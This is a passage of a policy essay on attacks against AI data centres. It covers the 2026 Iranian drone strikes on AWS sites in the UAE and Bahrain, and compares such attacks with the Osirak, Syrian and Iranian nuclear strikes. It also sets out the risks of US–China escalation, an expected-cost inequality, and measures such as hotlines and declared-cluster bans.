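The 2026 war in the Middle East provided the first good evidence of how long a damaged data centre can stay out of service. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE network went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Each zone is a group of data centres, and the other zones are supposed to keep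 a service running if one fails. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported damage to the buildings and the power supply, and further damage from the water used to fight fires. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

Amazon's repair forecasts grew worse over time. At first it expected restoration to take at least a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Within days it warned of a "prolonged" recovery, and by the end of April it expected the work to take months. Bahrain had also suffered a second disruption in March and damage to another zone in April. In September Amazon announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones, The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported. The company was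 still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Timing made a large difference, because Amazon began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed in April. The database company MongoDB recorded in its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that work still in Bahrain could no longer be moved or backed up.

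The strikes therefore did lasting damage to particular sites but did not stop the Gulf from building AI infrastructure. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of major projects generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. In July the United States gave two Emirati AI companies access to advanced chips without an export licence until April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Oracle told The National, in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), that it was adding sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but was reluctant to reveal all their locations.

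Builders also began to reconsider their designs. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster being built for OpenAI and its partners as the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. By September officials were considering spreading the later phases across the country, putting some facilities underground and adding air defences, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. If other countries copied these designs, later attacks would achieve less, and inspectors would find it harder to check compliance with an agreement.

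The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud data centres, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of attacking a training cluster. A bank can move its software to another region within days or weeks. A developer that lost a cluster of a million chips could restart its training run from a saved copy only if it found another cluster of similar size, and few exist. Losing one giant site might therefore delay a particular model by many months, even if the country's total computing capacity recovered quickly.

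### Construction and operation

Iran threatened Stargate UAE before the cluster was in service. An attack at that stage would differ in several ways from an attack on a working cluster.

| | Under construction | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Buildings, power connections and cooling equipment | The same, with signs of heat and power use |
| Evidence of purpose | Weak, since the owner may change its plans | Better, but the same chips can train models or serve customers |
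| What an attack would destroy | Buildings and equipment, but few chips | Chips, unsaved work and services that people use |
| How the owner could recover | Send its chips to another site | Replace the chips as well as the building |

Computing hardware accounts for most of the cost of a large AI data centre, and much of it arrives late in construction. An attack before the hardware arrives would cost the owner less than a later one, but could still cause a long delay. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site more than $500 million. At that rate, a 1 GW site would lose around $5 billion. The owner might avoid much of this loss by sending the chips elsewhere, if it could find power for them.

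The main weakness of attacking a cluster early enough to prevent training is the lack of evidence to justify it. A half-built data centre has trained nothing, and its owner may intend to use it mainly to serve customers. The finished model might provide better evidence, but by then the developer could have copied it, and destroying the cluster would not remove the copies.

Governments can act early without using force. While a site is under construction, they can refuse to export chips to it, ask the owner to explain its plans, or demand inspections before it opens. These steps can be reversed if their suspicions turn out to be wrong.

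### Osirak, Syria and Iran

Israel faced a similar choice over timing in 1981. That June it bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, to stop Iraq from producing plutonium for a bomb. The Iraqis had not yet loaded the fuel, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that an attack on a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but the attack's effect on its pursuit of a bomb is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no fully committed weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which was slower and technically harder than the reactor route. The attack may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Saddam more determined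 to have one. A decade later Iraq was approaching the ability to build a weapon, but the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The Security Council condemned Israel's attack, and the United States briefly held back fighter aircraft it had promised Israel.

Syria is a better case for the view that such attacks work. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. There is no public evidence that Syria built another. But Syria had depended on foreign help for the first one and descended into civil war in 2011, so the attack was not the only obstacle to rebuilding.

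Few governments protested, partly because Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018 and Syria denied having a reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could examine it. The agency needed almost four years to reach its conclusion, working from a site Syria had already cleared. An attack on a suspected AI project could likewise destroy the evidence for it.

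The Iranian programme was much larger and already in operation. Israel began attacking it on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Both aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated", but an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could start enriching some uranium again within months. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt a whole enrichment industry.

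Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Outsiders therefore knew less about the programme than before the attack. Russia and China condemned the strikes, while several Western governments supported their purpose. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran. Five months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

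Three cases are too few to show how often such attacks succeed, and each programme might have failed or changed course anyway. But they suggest that the result depends on how the attacked government responds. Syria apparently gave up, Iraq tried harder in secret, and Iran kept its material and shut out the inspectors.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Iraq and Syria each lost a single reactor that they could not easily replace. The United States has many large clusters, and its companies receive new chips every month, so destroying one cluster would be like destroying one of many reactors in a country that was quickly building more. Chips also lose their value within a few years, so some of the hardware destroyed in an attack would soon have been obsolete anyway.

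Iran's missing uranium is the closest parallel to a model that survives the loss of its cluster. But a developer can keep copies of a finished model in several countries and run it immediately on whatever chips are available, whereas Iran could not copy its uranium and would have had to enrich it further and build a weapon. An attacker who struck after training would have to destroy every copy, and could never be sure of having found them all.

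Nuclear inspectors also know fairly well what a reactor or an enrichment plant can produce, so an attack on one is less likely to hit a harmless project than an attack on a training cluster is. And the three countries had no nuclear weapons, unlike the United States and China.

### Attacks on a country cut off from new chips

An attack would delay a country much longer if the country could not replace its chips, which is what the draft treaty is meant to ensure for countries that refuse to join. Suppose such a country could increase its compute by only 10% a year through smuggling. If an attack destroyed 90% of its compute, the first formula gives a recovery time of about 24 years, compared with 2.5 years if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

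Better algorithms would remove most of that gain. If training became three times as efficient each year, the country could train models as capable as its old ones after about two years. If a research ban held the improvement to 12% a year, as Scher's more cautious estimate implies, the country would need about 11 years. The lasting delay would come mainly from the controls on chips and research, and a country under effective controls would be less likely to have a large cluster to attack.

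The United States and China could escape these limits more easily. Either could leave the agreement after an attack and try to restart production of training-capable chips, the United States with help from its allies and China in its own factories. The wait for new chips would depend on how much of the chip industry the agreement had closed down.

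## How threats against clusters could escalate to war

An attack on a rival's clusters could start a war even if it barely slowed the rival's AI. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama White House. He considers what each government would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting that it will arrive. One of his nine recommendations is that the US government run an exercise to work out when and how it might step in to prevent China from building AGI.

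A state that had fallen behind in AI could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltrating its sites or by hacking, according to passages from Stokes's report quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he calls bombing the final and most dangerous option. He also considers stealing the technology, which he thinks China's own alleged thefts would justify, though he notes that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for such work for decades.

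Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions (The Star, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first*, 2026, reprinted from the South China Morning Post). He was urging the government to prepare for a decision about force, not to attack. An exercise might even persuade officials that an attack would be a mistake. RAND already runs exercises on similar crises, in which participants work with someone playing the National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

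### How the press and critics responded

Some news outlets reported the exercise as a proposal to bomb China. The German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a "crazy proposal" for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* changed what a lagging state "could" do into what the United States "should" do. TechRadar and Wilkins both wrote that Stokes treated AGI as inevitable, although he declined to judge whether it would emerge.

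Critics also objected to what Stokes actually suggested. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that attacking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China could claim the same right to bomb American data centres.

A commentary in the Communist Party's Global Times called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It said that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that the idea could become official policy because people often move between CNAS and the US government. Neither the Global Times nor The Star quoted an official response from either government.

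The Global Times accused Stokes of floating a "preemptive" strike, but the South China Morning Post described strikes before China had developed AGI, which would be preventive. Few lawyers would accept a preventive strike as self-defence. The distinction between preemptive and preventive strikes might not reassure Chinese military planners, who would have to consider whether an American exercise was a rehearsal for one.

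### From a warning to a nuclear crisis

Suppose American intelligence suspects that a Chinese cluster is close to producing AGI, and the US government privately warns China to stop. The same steps could follow if China threatened an American cluster.

Even if China used a cluster only to serve customers, it could not prove this, because inspectors have no proven way to confirm how a large site is used without seeing secrets. Inspections would also help the United States plan an attack. Iraq faced a similar problem after it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, because it had kept too few records to convince inspectors later that the weapons were gone. AGI would be even harder to rule out because its arrival, Stokes warns, may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe.

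**The rival protects its clusters.** China could move chips to smaller sites and put air defences around the larger ones. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that data centres have guards against intruders but no protection from drones and missiles, so defending them against such attacks would probably involve the armed forces. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute already describes AI infrastructure as "key terrain" to defend. But American officials could read these precautions as signs of a secret military project, and might conclude that they had to act before they lost track of the chips.

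**One side mistakes spying for an attack.** American agencies would probably try to enter the cluster's networks to learn what it was training. An intruder who can read files can often damage them too, so Chinese engineers who discovered the intrusion might not know whether sabotage would follow. The danger would be greater if they found intruders in the networks that control nuclear weapons. An ordinary fault could also cause alarm, as in November 2026, when many people blamed a cyberattack for the outages.

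Cyber sabotage may be less dangerous than it seems. Studies of real incidents, surveys and simulated crises have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 of its centrifuges around 2010. This evidence supports Stokes's view of cyber sabotage, but few past cyberattacks threatened something a major power considered essential to its survival.

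**A strike leads to retaliation.** A military attack on Chinese territory would be much harder for Beijing to ignore. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would probably respond with conventional weapons, cyberattacks or economic measures. The Marathon Initiative (2023), a research group, warned that China could attack the American mainland with conventional weapons, which it once lacked the means to do. Retaliation against data centres would favour China, because the United States has far more AI compute to lose.

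The fighting could also spread to other disputes. Iran, for instance, threatened to attack Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid, according to The Washington Times (2026). Once governments regard clusters as legitimate targets, they can use threats against them as leverage in conflicts that have nothing to do with AI.

**The fighting threatens nuclear forces.** The same branch of China's armed forces operates both its conventional and nuclear missiles, and one type of missile can carry either kind of warhead. If American forces attacked Chinese missiles or command centres to protect themselves, Chinese leaders might think that the United States was trying to disarm them. AI could worsen that fear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which a country relies on to survive a first attack. If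 Chinese leaders believed that AI was about to make these forces easy to find, they might abandon their promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Either government could stop at any of these steps. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Strikes between nuclear powers can therefore end without nuclear war, but one short conflict is weak evidence of how a longer one over AGI would end.

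### When an attack would look worthwhile

A government deciding whether to attack would have to compare the danger it hoped to reduce with the danger of war. Let *p*₀ be the chance of the outcome it fears, such as Chinese dominance or a loss of control over AI, if it does nothing, and *p*₁ the chance if it attacks. Let *L* be the harm from that outcome, *q* the amount by which attacking raises the chance of war, and *W* the harm from war.

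expected cost without an attack = *p*₀*L*

expected cost with an attack = *p*₁*L* + *qW*

The attack looks worthwhile only if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *qW*

Suppose the government thinks an attack would reduce the chance of the feared outcome from 10% to 7% but add a 20% chance of war. The left side is then 0.03*L* and the right side 0.2*W*, so *L* must be more than about 6.7 times *W*. The next table shows the result under different assumptions. All figures are illustrative.

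| Assumption | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | *q* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 7% | 20% | 6.7*W* |
| The feared outcome is unlikely | 1% | 0.7% | 20% | 67*W* |
| It is likely, and an attack halves the risk | 50% | 25% | 20% | 0.8*W* |
| The rival will almost certainly fight | 10% | 7% | 80% | 27*W* |
| Covert sabotage does little but rarely causes war | 10% | 9% | 2% | 2*W* |
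| The attack makes the rival more dangerous | 10% | 12% | 20% | No value is high enough |

Much of the disagreement about attacking clusters comes from different estimates of these values. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, so he puts *p*₀ and *L* extremely high. Futurism, which published the article by Wilkins, called AGI a "fantasy", according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. On that view, *p*₀ is close to zero. Hartung and the Global Times emphasise *q* and *W*, the danger of war between nuclear powers.

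People who expect AGI still disagree about *L*. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the most important question is whether AGI could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal and so end the deterrence that has prevented war between superpowers. If it could, *L* might be as bad as losing a war. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would surprise rivals strategically only if its uses were visible and built into military capabilities. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state might fail to turn it into wealth and power. He also doubts that AGI is the central goal of China's AI developers. If it isn't, *p*₀ is lower. Both points weaken the case for the strikes his report is known for.

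*L* and *q* are also connected. Katzke (2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply a high risk of war between great powers. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, the state under attack would be fighting for its survival too. So anyone who assigns a very high value to *L* for that reason should also expect *q* to be high.

The cost of war, *W*, also needs care, because it combines a small chance of nuclear war with a larger chance of something much less destructive. Suppose a nuclear war would be 100 times as costly as a conventional one, and one in ten of the wars started by an attack would become nuclear. With *q* at 20%, the chances are 18% for a conventional war and 2% for a nuclear war:

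*qW* = (0.18 × 1) + (0.02 × 100) = 2.18

Nuclear war accounts for 92% of that expected harm. At the starting values of *p*₀ and *p*₁, the feared outcome would have to be about 73 times as bad as a conventional war, or almost three-quarters as bad as a nuclear one. The decision would therefore depend mostly on the chance of nuclear escalation, which nobody can estimate well.

A government that fears human extinction might accept even that risk. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would kill about an eighth as many people as extinction. So even if every war the attack caused were that deadly, *L* would be about eight times *W* before counting future generations, which is slightly above the threshold of 6.7. But the calculation assumes that the attack permanently reduced the danger. An attack that merely delayed the rival would reduce the danger only if someone used the extra time to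 make AI safer or reach an agreement.

The inequality also compares an attack only with doing nothing. If negotiations could reduce the danger from 10% to 8% without adding any risk of war, an attack that reduced it to 7% would be only one percentage point better. *L* would then have to exceed 20 times *W*.

### Why a closing window encourages an early attack

Waiting usually gives a government better evidence, but it can make an attack less effective. Suppose that a year before a rival finishes its project, officials put the danger at 10% and think an attack would halve it. Near the end, better intelligence raises their estimate to 20%. By then the rival has copied its models and dispersed its chips, so an attack would reduce the danger only to 18%. The benefit of attacking has fallen from five percentage points to two, even though the estimated danger has doubled. Once the rival has copied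 a finished model widely, the benefit may be close to zero.

Officials who expect this have a reason to attack while their evidence is still weak. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even the pursuit of a decisive AI advantage could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who usually opposed war but argued after 1945 for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had atomic bombs. Each side can also make the other seem to have less time to act. If China disperses its chips because it fears an attack, the United States has less time in which an attack would work.

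The United States faced a similar decision in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities to prevent its first atomic test. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, which amounts to saying that *L* in the inequality was too low. China and the United States have not fought a war since, but the case is less reassuring if AGI would matter far more than a small nuclear arsenal.

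### Hotlines and stated red lines

A hotline could help either government explain a fault, a false alarm or an unauthorised operation before the other responded. The AI incident channel that the United States and China are setting up could do some of this, and Stokes recommends putting AGI on the agenda of their talks. But a hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

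Messages between governments must also reach the people who could start the fighting. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States told Moscow that its navy would drop small explosive charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The submarines apparently never received the message. One captain reportedly thought war might have begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. A spy operation inside an AI cluster could cause similar confusion if local commanders did not know what their leaders had told each other.

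Stated red lines could prevent a rival from crossing a limit by accident, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their escalation ladders clear. But announcing a red line can also make it hard for a leader to back down. In 2012 President Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. When Syria used them on a large scale the next year, he threatened to attack, then accepted a deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. Critics said he had damaged American credibility. A president who remembered this criticism might attack a cluster on doubtful evidence to avoid looking weak.

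A promise by two governments to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks would be easier to define than a red line at AGI. It would address the most dangerous misunderstanding about cyber operations without requiring either government to reveal its AI research. Neither could be sure the other was keeping the promise, but each would know that any intrusion it found was a serious violation.

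### Remote clusters and a ban on attacking them

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend locating AI data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, so the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate. Distance from cities matters little for training, because the chips need fast links to each other but not to customers. However, a remote location would not protect people who depended on the site's services, and moving the largest existing clusters, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, would be expensive.

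Remote sites could also make an attack more tempting. If they reduced the added chance of war from 20% to 10%, *L* would have to exceed only 3.3 times *W* instead of 6.7 times. Each attack would be less dangerous, but governments might attack more often. Any measure that makes a limited strike safer could likewise make governments more willing to order one.

A ban on attacking clusters would aim to prevent strikes altogether. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite several crises. The United States and China could similarly exchange lists of their clusters. The lists would be a first step towards inspections, though they would also help an attacker if the ban failed.

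An unconditional ban on attacking clusters would protect dangerous projects as well as harmless ones. It would remove the threat that MAIM relies on and conflict with Article XII of the draft treaty, which allows force against violators. Governments could limit the ban to clusters they had declared and opened to inspection. This would give each government a reason to declare its sites, and an attack on a declared cluster would break a promise as well as international law. Undeclared clusters would remain the most likely cause of a crisis, because a government that suspected one would have no inspectors' reports to reassure it and would not have promised to leave the cluster alone.
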